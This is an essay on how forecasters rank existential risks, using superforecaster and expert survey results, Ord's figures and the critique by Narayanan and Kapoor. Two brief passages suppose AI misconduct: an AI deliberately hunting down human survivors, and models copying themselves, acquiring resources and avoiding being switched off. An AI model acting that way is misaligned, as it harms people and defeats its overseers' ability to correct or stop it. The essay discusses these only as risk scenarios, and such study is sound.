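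The psychiatrist Scott Alexander offers a plausible reason for this reversal on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. People in bunkers and on remote islands would survive the explosions of a nuclear war and probably any winter that followed, and even a terrible pandemic might miss some isolated groups. An AI system could deliberately hunt down the survivors. The 2008 conference guests showed the same reversal, rating AI less likely than nuclear war to kill a billion people but more likely to cause extinction.

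The ranking depends on the date too.

| Superforecasters' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Superforecasters ranked nuclear war first on both measures for the period to 2030, judging it 50 times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe and ten times as likely to cause extinction. AI's risk rises relative to nuclear war's over longer periods because nuclear weapons already exist, whereas the superforecasters expected AI to become dangerous only later. A minister with a ten-year plan and a foundation that cares about the whole century could therefore use the same table and name different hazards as the most urgent.

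The result also depends on which part of the group one looks at. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares yearly risks of extinction from 2023 to 2100. With zeros excluded, the fifth-percentile risk is about seven times as high for nuclear war as for AI, so the least worried forecasters seem to have ranked nuclear war above AI even for extinction. This is only suggestive, because the person at the fifth percentile may not be the same for both risks. But the superforecasters' median does hide a disagreement about the order of the risks as well as their size.

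### Different experts for different rows

In the expert column for catastrophe, the figures of 12% for AI and 8% for nuclear war come from different groups of experts, so they don't show that experts consider AI the bigger danger. Wash Park Prophet reads them that way, reporting that domain experts saw an AI catastrophe as 50% more likely than a nuclear one.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that "domain experts" there means AI experts, of whom 30 answered the catastrophe question and 29 the extinction question. Williams uses the term for biological risk experts. The tournament generally separated specialists in a hazard from experts in other fields, so the nuclear row presumably shows nuclear specialists' views. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours that the figures for any cause cover all the experts in the project.

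The column therefore doesn't show that any expert ranked AI above nuclear war. AI specialists put AI at 12% and nuclear specialists put nuclear war at 8%. The AI specialists may have thought nuclear war even more likely than 12%, or the nuclear specialists may have thought AI much less likely than 8%. The experts' figures for the separate causes of catastrophe add up to about 24%, more than the 20% that the experts as a whole gave for any cause. This may be because different groups gave the figures, but medians from a single group can also fail to add up.

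The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. Some people are more worried about everything. This general worry largely cancels out when one person compares two hazards, but not when one group judges AI and another judges nuclear war. A hazard can then rank high in a table because its panel attracted worried people.

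The panels were also small and unusual. The biological risk panel had 14 members, eight of them graduate students, and only seven answered the final survey that produced the figures in the table. The organisers recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams warns that her panel is not a representative sample of the field. About 42% of the experts said they had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI and engineered pandemics is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was himself worried about AI, wrote afterwards that he had noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

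Williams writes that all the groups, including the domain experts, considered biological risk the least likely of the three human-made hazards to cause a catastrophe or extinction. The medians fit this for catastrophe but not for extinction, where biological specialists gave engineered pathogens 1% and nuclear specialists gave nuclear war 0.55%. She may be right about the experts as a single group, which would be a better basis for a ranking than the column of specialists because its members all answered about every hazard.

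The superforecasters' columns mostly avoid this problem because nearly the same people forecast each hazard. Of the 89 superforecasters, 88 gave forecasts for AI and 73 took part in the final survey on pathogens. But they had no special knowledge of most of the subjects, and they earned their good records on questions about the next year or two.

### How far the rankings agree

Hadshar writes that superforecasters and Ord agree on the ratios between the risks, though not on their absolute size. That is true for nuclear war and natural hazards, which differ by roughly a factor of ten in both tables, but not for AI. Ord thinks AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters' median estimates for extinction put it at about five times as dangerous.

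Ord and the superforecasters disagree even more about second place. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is 33 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war is seven times their figure for engineered pathogens. At least one of these comparisons must be wrong by a factor of more than ten, unless the difference comes from what they were estimating, since Ord counts permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction. They agree most closely on nuclear war, a hazard that has existed since 1945, which Ord puts at 0.1% and the superforecasters at 0.074%. The superforecasters' figure for engineered pathogens is about 330 times lower than Ord's, and their figure for AI is 26 times lower.

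Aird's (2020) database places both rankings among a larger set of estimates, sorted by hazard, and includes what each person had tried to estimate and their caveats. For AI, the figures run from 0.05% to 50%. The lowest comes from James Fodor, whose reply to Ord put existential risk from AI over the next century at half of Ord's figure for nuclear war. If both figures are right, nuclear war ranks above AI. Fodor added that nobody should take his estimates very seriously, and that he gave them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who estimated about 10%, said that he had made the number up and would give different ones if asked again.

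Few of the people in the database estimated several hazards at once. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong did so in a 2015 report, which gave AI a range from 0 to 10%, nuclear war 0.005% and a major asteroid impact 0.00013%. AI ranks first if the true figure is near the top of their range and last if it is near the bottom. Aird also warns that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the estimators had probably read one another's work and talked to one another. A second table that puts AI first may therefore add little evidence to the first table.

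Copying the numbers can introduce errors. Aird records Fodor's estimate for AI as 0.05%, while Hadshar gives 0.0005%. For Pamlin and Armstrong, Aird lists 0.0001% each for synthetic biology and pandemics, while Williams gives 0.01% for biological risk. In both cases the figures differ by a factor of about a hundred, as they would if someone had read a fraction as a percentage. An error of that size is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring rows in these tables.

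### What has changed since 2022

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Alexander found that forecasters on the website Metaculus had responded to the first months of rapid progress by raising their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later. If the tournament's superforecasters had raised their estimate by the same factor, from 2.13% to about 5%, they would have ranked AI above nuclear war for catastrophe as well as extinction.

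Alexander doubted that this would happen. Most participants already expected human-level AI by 2100, so news that it might come sooner would not change much for someone who thought it safe. When the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, most kept their estimates. In a survey after the tournament, the 78 superforecasters who answered put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Faster progress should therefore raise their estimate, but not close to Ord's.

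More discussion didn't settle the matter either. In a later project that Karger described to 80,000 Hours, 22 people, some very worried about AI and others sceptical, spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, and neither group moved much. The researchers looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups together, and expected the best of these to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100 and gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome within a thousand years, 40% and 30%, so they disagreed mostly about timing. This fits the table of dates above, where AI's rank depends on how far ahead one looks.

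The nuclear row has also become less certain. PR Newswire's *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace?* announced a later study by the institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The median expert gave a 5% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and superforecasters gave 1%. The tournament's superforecasters had put the chance of a nuclear war that kills about 800 million people at 0.5% by 2030 and 1.83% by 2050, which implies roughly 1.5% by 2045. A war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Either at least one of the superforecasters' figures is wrong, or the group became less worried between the two studies. If 1% is right, and half of the wars it covers would kill fewer than 800 million people, the chance of the larger war falls to about what the tournament's superforecasters gave AI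 by mid-century, and nuclear war would at best tie with AI instead of ranking above it.

*Assessing near-term accuracy* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the tournament's short-run questions, so those results give no reason to trust one group's ranking over the other's. Both groups underestimated AI progress, so the probabilities in the AI rows may be too low.

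In June 2026, the AI experts on the institute's panel gave median probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2100 of 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Both are below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022, although AI had become far more capable in the meantime. The change of panel probably explains some of the difference, since the tournament had recruited partly among people who already worked on existential risk.

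The 2026 panel has a clear advantage over the tournament's expert column because the same experts estimated both the AI risk and the total risk. Their median estimate of AI's share of the total was about two thirds with rapid progress, which is more than all other hazards combined, but only 30% with slow progress. The figures don't show where nuclear war or pandemics would rank separately.

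## Whether probabilities for different hazards are comparable

A ranking of hazards is useful only if forecasters answered the same question about each one. If a table gives AI 5% and nuclear war 1%, readers will take AI to be five times as dangerous. But the forecasters may have counted different outcomes, used different time horizons, or made different assumptions about prevention efforts. They may also have classified a disaster with two causes under different hazards, relied on different kinds of evidence, or answered in different formats. Two figures are comparable only if none of these differences could explain the gap between them.

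Some of the mismatches might double a figure. Others can change it by a factor of several hundred thousand.

### Different outcomes

In the 2022 tournament, the choice of outcome affected the probabilities for some hazards much more than others. For AI, the superforecasters' median probability of catastrophe was about 6 times their median probability of extinction, the smallest ratio for any hazard. For natural pathogens, it was more than 500 times as high, the largest ratio.

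Superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38% and the probability of catastrophe from natural pandemics at 1%. A reader who finds these figures in separate articles, and doesn't notice that they measure different outcomes, could wrongly conclude that pandemics are nearly three times as dangerous. The same superforecasters gave AI the higher probability of both extinction and catastrophe.

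Differing definitions of the outcome are the easiest mismatch to fix, because whoever writes the question can set the definition, as the tournament's organisers did. They still have to choose which outcome to define. AI and nuclear war swap ranks depending on whether the outcome is catastrophe or extinction, so a table needs a column for each outcome.

Seth Baum's article on quantifying existential catastrophe, a reply to the review of methods by Beard, Rowe and Fox, examines how the severity of an event relates to the probability of an existential catastrophe. The simplest calculation multiplies the probability of an event of each severity by the chance that humanity never recovers from it, then adds up the results. This helps show where two forecasters differ, since they may agree about how likely a nuclear war is and disagree only about recovery.

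### Different dates

If a hazard is equally dangerous every year, anyone can convert a probability from one period to another. A probability p over T years becomes

1 − (1 − p)^(t/T)

over t years. The superforecasters gave separate figures for 2030 and 2100, so we can check whether the formula works for their forecasts of catastrophe, counting 8 years to 2030 and 78 to 2100.

| Hazard | Forecast for 2100 | What the formula gives for 2030 | Forecast for 2030 |
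|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.42% | 0.50% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The formula works quite well for nuclear war, but for AI it gives a figure 22 times too high, because the superforecasters expected nearly all the danger from AI to come later. A table that converts everyone's estimates to a yearly risk therefore makes AI look much more urgent than the forecasters thought. Asking about the same dates for every hazard, and preferably about several dates, would fix this.

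Estimates that cover different periods often cover different outcomes too. In a project that brought together 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about AI risk, the sceptics put the risk from AI at 0.1% by 2100 and 30% within 1,000 years. At a constant yearly risk, 0.1% by 2100 would grow to only about 1.3% over 1,000 years. But Karger told 80,000 Hours that the 1,000-year question covered extinction and also cases in which AI caused the population to fall by at least half and human wellbeing to fall a lot. So timing may not explain the whole difference between the sceptics' two answers.

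### Whether people try to prevent the harm

Suppose the chance that a huge asteroid hits the Earth this century is one in a million if nobody intervenes. If engineers could deflect 99 out of 100 such asteroids, the chance would fall to one in 100 million. A minister deciding whether to pay for deflection needs the first figure. The second assumes that the deflection programme exists, so using it might lead her to cancel the programme that keeps the risk low.

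A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks it is easy to leave human efforts out of an estimate for asteroids, since people don't cause asteroids. It is also fairly easy for climate change. Without policies to cut emissions, a company gains almost nothing by cutting its own, so forecasters can describe what would happen if nobody tried.

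The reader found no baseline for AI risk without prevention. If forecasters leave out all human activity, the risk is zero, because only people build AI. If they leave out only safety work, they have to imagine companies that don't care whether their products do what customers want. Real companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so nobody can clearly separate that development from prevention.

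The reader concludes that probabilities of an AI catastrophe are "entirely useless", which goes too far, because a baseline doesn't have to be natural to be useful. Forecasters could assume that governments pass no new laws on AI and that companies keep spending the same share of their budgets on safety. They could then answer again assuming that governments pass a particular law, and the difference between the answers would be an estimate of the law's effect. The RAND researchers recommend the same approach for forecasts of advanced AI.

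Forecasts for other hazards have the same problem. A nuclear forecast needs a baseline because people built the weapons and maintain the treaties and hotlines that make a war less likely. Ord's estimates for all hazards assume a serious response, and without one he would roughly double the total. A factor of two hardly affects the gap between AI and asteroids in his table, but it could affect the gap between AI and engineered pandemics if people responded to one and neglected the other.

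Even asteroid risk can be estimated well only if we ignore what people might do. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, writes that scientists can reliably estimate how often an asteroid of the size that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth, but that nobody has good data on whether humanity would deflect one. Deflection technology might also let somebody steer an asteroid towards the Earth. One forum writer thought it overconfident to put the chance of such misuse this century below 1 in 10,000. titotal disagrees, arguing that very few people want to kill billions, that dozens or hundreds of them would have to cooperate, and that it is harder to hit a planet than to miss it. This argument relies on judgments about human motives and has no more of a track record than most arguments about AI. If the chance that someone ended humanity this way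 were even 1 in 100,000, it would be ten times Ord's figure for natural impacts.

### Disasters with more than one cause

AI might help somebody design a pathogen, or it might make a war between great powers more likely. Forecasters then have to decide whether to count the resulting disaster under AI, or under pandemics or war.

Suppose everyone agrees that, over a century, there is a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe on its own, a 1% chance that somebody engineers a catastrophic pandemic without AI, and a 2% chance that somebody engineers one with help from AI. For simplicity, assume that at most one of these happens.

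| Where forecasters count the pandemic made with AI | AI | Engineered pandemics | Sum of the two rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Under pandemics | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Under both | 4% | 3% | 7% |

All three tables in this example reflect the same beliefs about the future, but AI ranks first in two of them and second in the other. If the two rows come from different groups of specialists, the reader can't tell which convention each group followed, and the overlap may be counted twice or not at all.

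The overlap could be large. In Karger's project, a war of at least a year between major powers before 2030 was one of the events that would have changed the worried group's estimates of AI risk the most. He suggested that the group might expect such a war to speed up investment in AI, and that more investment might also increase biological risk. A single disaster could then belong in the rows for war, AI and pandemics.

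The question can include a rule, such as counting a disaster under AI if it would not have happened without AI. A pandemic made with AI's help then goes in both rows, because it would not have happened without the pathogen either. The rows no longer add up to the total, but the minister can sensibly rank hazards by these figures, because each one is the amount of risk that would disappear if that hazard did. The rule will become harder to apply as AI spreads. If most biologists use AI, forecasters would have to guess whether a particular pathogen would have existed without it.

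### Different kinds of evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroids as the one existential risk for which we can derive a probability from data and theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can estimate how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises and extend the trend to impacts larger than any observed. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and destroy global agriculture. Combining the two estimates gives the probability of a catastrophic impact.

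The method doesn't carry over to hazards that depend on people, even when there is plenty of data. titotal tried it on terrorism. In a list of over 13,000 attacks across 50 years, researchers had found a power law, a regular relationship between the number of deaths in an attack and how rare such attacks are. Extending the power-law line to the whole world population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously. The data span about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation adds seven more. If the line curved slightly downwards, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower. The line's slope also changed considerably during the 50 years, as one would expect when technology and politics change, whereas asteroid orbits don't change in a comparable way.

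AI has caused too few deaths for us to fit a trend line, and deaths from today's systems would be weak evidence about the future systems that worry people.

Calculated probabilities have a weakness of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster really gives the probability on the assumption that her argument is sound. Her theory could be wrong, her model could misrepresent the problem, or she could have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full probability is

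(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

Suppose a physicist calculates that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case.

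This narrows the difference between calculated and judged risks, since somebody has to judge how likely the argument is to be flawed. But a flaw would matter less for asteroids than for most hazards. Even if the model of dust and harvests were completely wrong, asteroids could not end civilisation more often than large ones hit the Earth. The impact record limits how often they do, but nobody has a similar upper limit for AI.

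People can also easily make large errors when they guess the probability of rare events. titotal imagines Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and, wanting to be humble, gives a 5% chance that the one at Yellowstone has a huge eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's is about 700 times too high. A volcanologist could correct Ed with the geological record, but there is no such record to correct AI experts if they are making the same mistake.

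The review by Beard, Rowe and Fox compares the methods that produce such figures on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to researchers with few resources, and usefulness for policy. The reviewers found no single best method, but complained that people often rely on poor applications of a method when better ones are available. Baum reviewed the same methods and concluded that the easier ones generally give worse results. Asking people for their opinions, the usual method for AI, is about the easiest. A table that ranks AI against asteroids therefore puts some of the easiest estimates to make beside one that rests on decades of astronomy and physics.

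### Percentages and one-in-X answers

In the experiment with lightning and other rare events that Grace describes, the Forecasting Research Institute went back to people from a sample of 912 college graduates who had already answered in percentages. Their first answer for AI had been between the superforecasters' median and the experts', but their probabilities of extinction by 2100 fell enormously in the follow-up:

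| | Asked for a percentage | Shown rare events and asked for 1 in X | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

The effect of the answer format on a ranking depends on where the figures for the other hazards come from. Ord's figure for asteroids is one in a million. Compared with that, AI is 20,000 times as dangerous as asteroids if we use the public's percentage answer, and one thirtieth as dangerous if we use their 1-in-X answer. But AI's share of the public's total changed much less, from two fifths in percentages to one half in 1-in-X answers, because the AI figure and the total fell by a similar factor. Changing the format may therefore do little harm to a ranking if the same people judge every hazard in the same way, but great harm if the table combines their judgments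 with measured risks.

The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which mattered more. Karger told 80,000 Hours about another follow-up, in which the researchers removed the rarest events from the list. Several people were choosing the lowest number they had seen, whatever it was. They may have had no idea of the probability, or they may have meant that it was very low.

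titotal attributes the fall to anchoring, the tendency for a number that people have just seen to pull their estimates towards it. Anchoring could also explain the high answers, because everyday percentages nearly always lie between 1 and 100, and people rarely write 0.00001%. Whichever it is, at least one set of answers must be wrong by several factors of ten.

Examples can also raise people's estimates. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to about 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. One person's guess is weak evidence, but researchers could look for the best format in a similar way, by asking about rare events whose frequency they know, such as deaths from lightning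 or falling fridges, and seeing which format gives the most accurate answers. In 2024 Karger said that a study led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov had begun to do this. Forecasts from the first few hundred people suggested that some formats work better than others, though Karger did not know whether the result would hold up.

The Forecasting Research Institute had not run the 1-in-X test on experts or superforecasters when a member of its team discussed the tournament's results. He expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public is large enough to make it worth checking. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better methods for low probabilities among the institute's five topics for future research.

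Format also affects how people read a ranking. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20 people" more alarming than "5%", though the risks are the same. It recommends frequencies for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but advises against comparing 1-in-X figures with different denominators. Ord's estimates are in that form, and those for AI, nuclear war and asteroids would be easier to compare as 100,000 in a million, 1,000 in a million and 1 in a million. A common denominator only helps readers understand the estimates. It doesn't correct errors in the experts' judgments.

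### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor think that these problems make the probabilities for AI unfit for government use. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons. It can't simply cite a forecaster's number, especially when the policy is costly and the costs fall mainly on some people, as they would if it banned the open release of AI models.
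2. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, from a reliable theory, or by appealing to her own judgment.
3. There are no suitable past cases for AI extinction. The extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution tell us nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
4. There is no reliable theory either, since the main unknowns are technological progress and governance.
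5. That leaves judgment, and the judgments vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave it practically zero.
6. Track records can't tell us whose judgment to trust.

They conclude that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of possible risks and would help even if the risk were negligible. They do not object to forecasts as an academic exercise or as a guide for companies.

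Step 6 is the most surprising, because track records are the usual reason for trusting a forecaster. Someone may be good at predicting elections and bad at predicting AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor also make a mathematical point. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They ask how many forecasts it would take before there was a 95% chance that the better forecaster had the better score.

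Write ε for the floor, which is 0.01 here.

- The two approaches differ only when the true probability is below ε, which happens in a fraction ε of cases.
- In those cases, the better forecaster's average advantage is about ε on the logarithmic score and ε² on the Brier score. Over all cases, her advantage is therefore about ε² or ε³.
- Luck also affects the scores. Its variance is about 0.1 per forecast, so after N forecasts the average score typically varies by √(0.1 ÷ N).
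- Luck has to become much smaller than the advantage, which requires N to be around 1 ÷ ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1 ÷ ε⁶ for the Brier score.

That means about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on the set-up. The two forecasters answer different questions, so the better one may score worse because her questions had more surprising answers. If both answered the same questions, luck would affect their scores equally wherever their forecasts agreed, and by the same kind of calculation about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the rest don't help tell the two forecasters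 apart. A test that asked only about such rare events would therefore need roughly 1,000 questions. About five of the events would happen, while the cautious forecaster would have predicted ten.

Researchers can find enough rare events with known frequencies to ask a forecaster a thousand questions, so they could discover that she never gives a probability below 1%. But they can't discover whether her probability for AI is also too high, since accuracy about lightning may not carry over to AI. The remaining problem in step 6 is the lack of similar cases, which is also the problem in step 3.

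Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the errors to be overestimates. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of her range.

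The last reason is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge in a note, the scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting the mean of her range. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, the mean is about 5%, which is also the right figure for calculating expected deaths.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. That view about freedom is defensible, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk. A reader objected that forecasts could be wrong in either direction, and that governments should also want policies that work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. This is a probability judgment about the same unprecedented event, expressed in words, and it has no better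 track record than the numbers they reject.

### What better questions can repair

Every mismatch in this section also affects people who compare hazards in words, and their listeners are less likely to notice it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of human extinction at about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to show that people interpret the same numbers very differently, since 15% is about a thousand times the figure they would call techno-optimism. But listeners could notice the difference only because she gave a number. They might have thought they agreed with her if she had just called herself an optimist.

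However, noticing a mismatch doesn't remove it. A careful question can specify the outcome and the date almost completely. It can also specify the baseline and the rule for disasters with two causes, but someone has to choose these, and a different choice might change the ranking. Using one format for every hazard helps the comparison between AI and pandemics more than the comparison between AI and asteroids, because the rate of asteroid impacts, unlike the risks from AI and pandemics, doesn't have to be guessed.

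Whatever the question, the probabilities for some hazards rest on measured rates and those for others on judgement. Defenders of the numbers rightly reply that a forecaster can summarise mixed evidence in one probability and that expected deaths depend on the probability alone, so a judged 1% and a measured 1% deserve equal weight in a calculation of expected deaths today. But the judged figure may not last. In Karger's project, the sceptics would have raised their estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models, concluded that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A single finding is unlikely to change the estimated rate of large asteroid impacts tenfold, unless astronomers find an asteroid heading towards Earth. A ranking should therefore give the evidence behind each probability and how much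 plausible new findings would change it.

A mismatch also matters more when the gap between two probabilities is small. In Ord's table, the risk from AI is three times the risk from engineered pandemics, and a different baseline or a different rule for shared disasters could easily reverse that order. The risk from AI is 100,000 times the risk from asteroids, and of the mismatches discussed here, only a change of format has produced an effect that large, in a survey of the public.

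Better questions also don't make experts agree. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the tournament discussed their forecasts for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group materially changed the other's views. Both groups had the same definitions and dates, so most of the remaining gap is probably a real disagreement about the risks.

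## From a ranking of risks to a choice of priorities

Suppose the minister had a table of hazards in which every row used the same definition, dates and assumptions. Premise 4 holds that she would make better decisions with it than without it. She would know which catastrophe was most probable. But to decide how to spend her budget, she also needs to know how much her money would reduce each probability, and a list of probabilities doesn't show that.

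### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruist groups usually compare problems on three factors. In *Our list of the most pressing world problems*, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, calls them scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how many individuals a problem affects and how badly. A problem is neglected if few people or dollars are already working on it, and tractable if extra resources would achieve a lot. An older version of the framework, described in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, made tractability precise by defining it as the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources spent on it. The three factors then combine roughly like this:

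good per extra dollar = good done by solving the whole problem × share solved if resources double ÷ resources already spent.

The probability of a catastrophe affects only the first factor, and the other two can easily outweigh it. According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, climate finance comes to about $1.6 trillion, while total spending against worst-case pandemics is probably under $10 billion. An extra $10 million would increase pandemic spending by at least 0.1% and climate spending by about 0.0006%. If the two problems were equally large and equally tractable, the money would do at least 160 times as much good against pandemics as against climate change.

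80,000 Hours currently puts loss of control over AI at the top of its list, followed by people using AI to seize power, and then catastrophic pandemics. Preventable diseases in poorer countries rank well below these, although they kill around 10 million people every year and an AI catastrophe may never happen. 80,000 Hours also considers the risks from AI neglected, with fewer than 10,000 people working to reduce them. It added AI power grabs near the top only in 2025, and says only a handful of people work on them. It is "pretty sure" that its ordering is wrong in at least some ways.

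Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, uses the same three factors. *Strategic Cause Selection* illustrates them with lead poisoning, which causes over 1.5 million deaths a year but used to attract only $10–15 million in annual philanthropy. Malaria and tuberculosis attracted about a hundred times more, though their health burdens are similar. After a study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the authorities acted, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%. The funder could therefore judge all three factors from data.

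Coefficient Giving says that over the past decade it has given more weight to importance, its word for scale, and somewhat less to tractability, because tractability is hard to assess a few years ahead. That is sensible for a funder willing to back long shots, but it makes the funder's priorities depend more on how probable and how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. For AI, those are the judgments that experts disagree about most.

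### The largest risk and the best use of a budget

Suppose a budget could cut a 10% risk of extinction by one part in 10,000, or a 0.1% risk by one part in 50. Either catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive.

| Risk now | Share of it the budget removes | Probability removed | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50,000 | 160,000 |

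The minister should spend the money on the smaller risk, where it removes twice as much probability. The larger risk is 100 times as likely, but the same budget reduces the smaller one by a proportion 200 times as large.

Asteroids may be a real example of this. They rank near the bottom of Ord's table, yet Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous ones saved lives, including future lives, at an expected cost of fourteen cents each. Astronomers knew what to look for and could finish much of the search. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much a million dollars of AI safety research reduces the risk from AI.

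A ranking by probability can still be a reasonable starting point when the gaps between the risks are enormous. By Ord's figures, a dollar spent on asteroids would do as much good as a dollar spent on AI only if it removed a share of the risk 100,000 times as large. For engineered pandemics, the share would have to be only three times as large, which could easily happen.

The best use of money also changes as people spend it. 80,000 Hours doesn't want everyone to work on its top problem, because further work achieves less as the best opportunities run out. A government large enough to use up the good opportunities should divide its budget so that the last dollar spent on each hazard removes the same amount of harm.

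### Why the top estimate is usually too high

Suppose a funder estimates the good done per dollar for thirty projects and picks the project with the highest estimate. She should expect it to do less good than she estimated, even if her estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it comes from the act of choosing. Some estimates are too high by chance and others too low, and the highest is more likely than the rest to be too high.

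*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows how large the effect can be. If three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 too high on average. With thirty options, it will be about 2 too high.

The effect is worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated thirty charitable projects whose true value, in lives saved per million dollars, varied with a standard deviation of 100. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for fifteen "grounded" projects and 200 for fifteen "speculative" ones, which were no better or worse on average. Over 10,000 runs, a funder who picked the highest estimate chose a speculative project 93% of the time, and about 70% of her choices were wrong. She would have saved nearly twice as many lives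 by ignoring the speculative projects and taking the best grounded one.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before doing the analysis:

adjusted value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior, where α = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²).

In the simulation, α is 0.8 for grounded projects and 0.2 for speculative ones. With a prior of zero, a speculative project needs an estimate four times as high as a grounded project's to rank equally with it. When titotal applied the correction, the funder chose correctly about 75% of the time.

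A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worries that effective altruists may make this mistake when they compare causes, since the value of AI safety research is far more uncertain than the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash. The same could be true of a table of hazards, where the estimate for AI is also among the least reliable. Suppose a minister thought, before reading any forecasts, that AI and engineered pandemics each carried a 0.1% risk. She then reads Ord's 10% and 3.3%, and gives his AI figure a weight of 0.2 and his pandemic figure a weight of 0.5. Averaging on a logarithmic scale, she gets about 0.25% for AI and 0.58% for pandemics, and the order reverses. (The weights are invented.)

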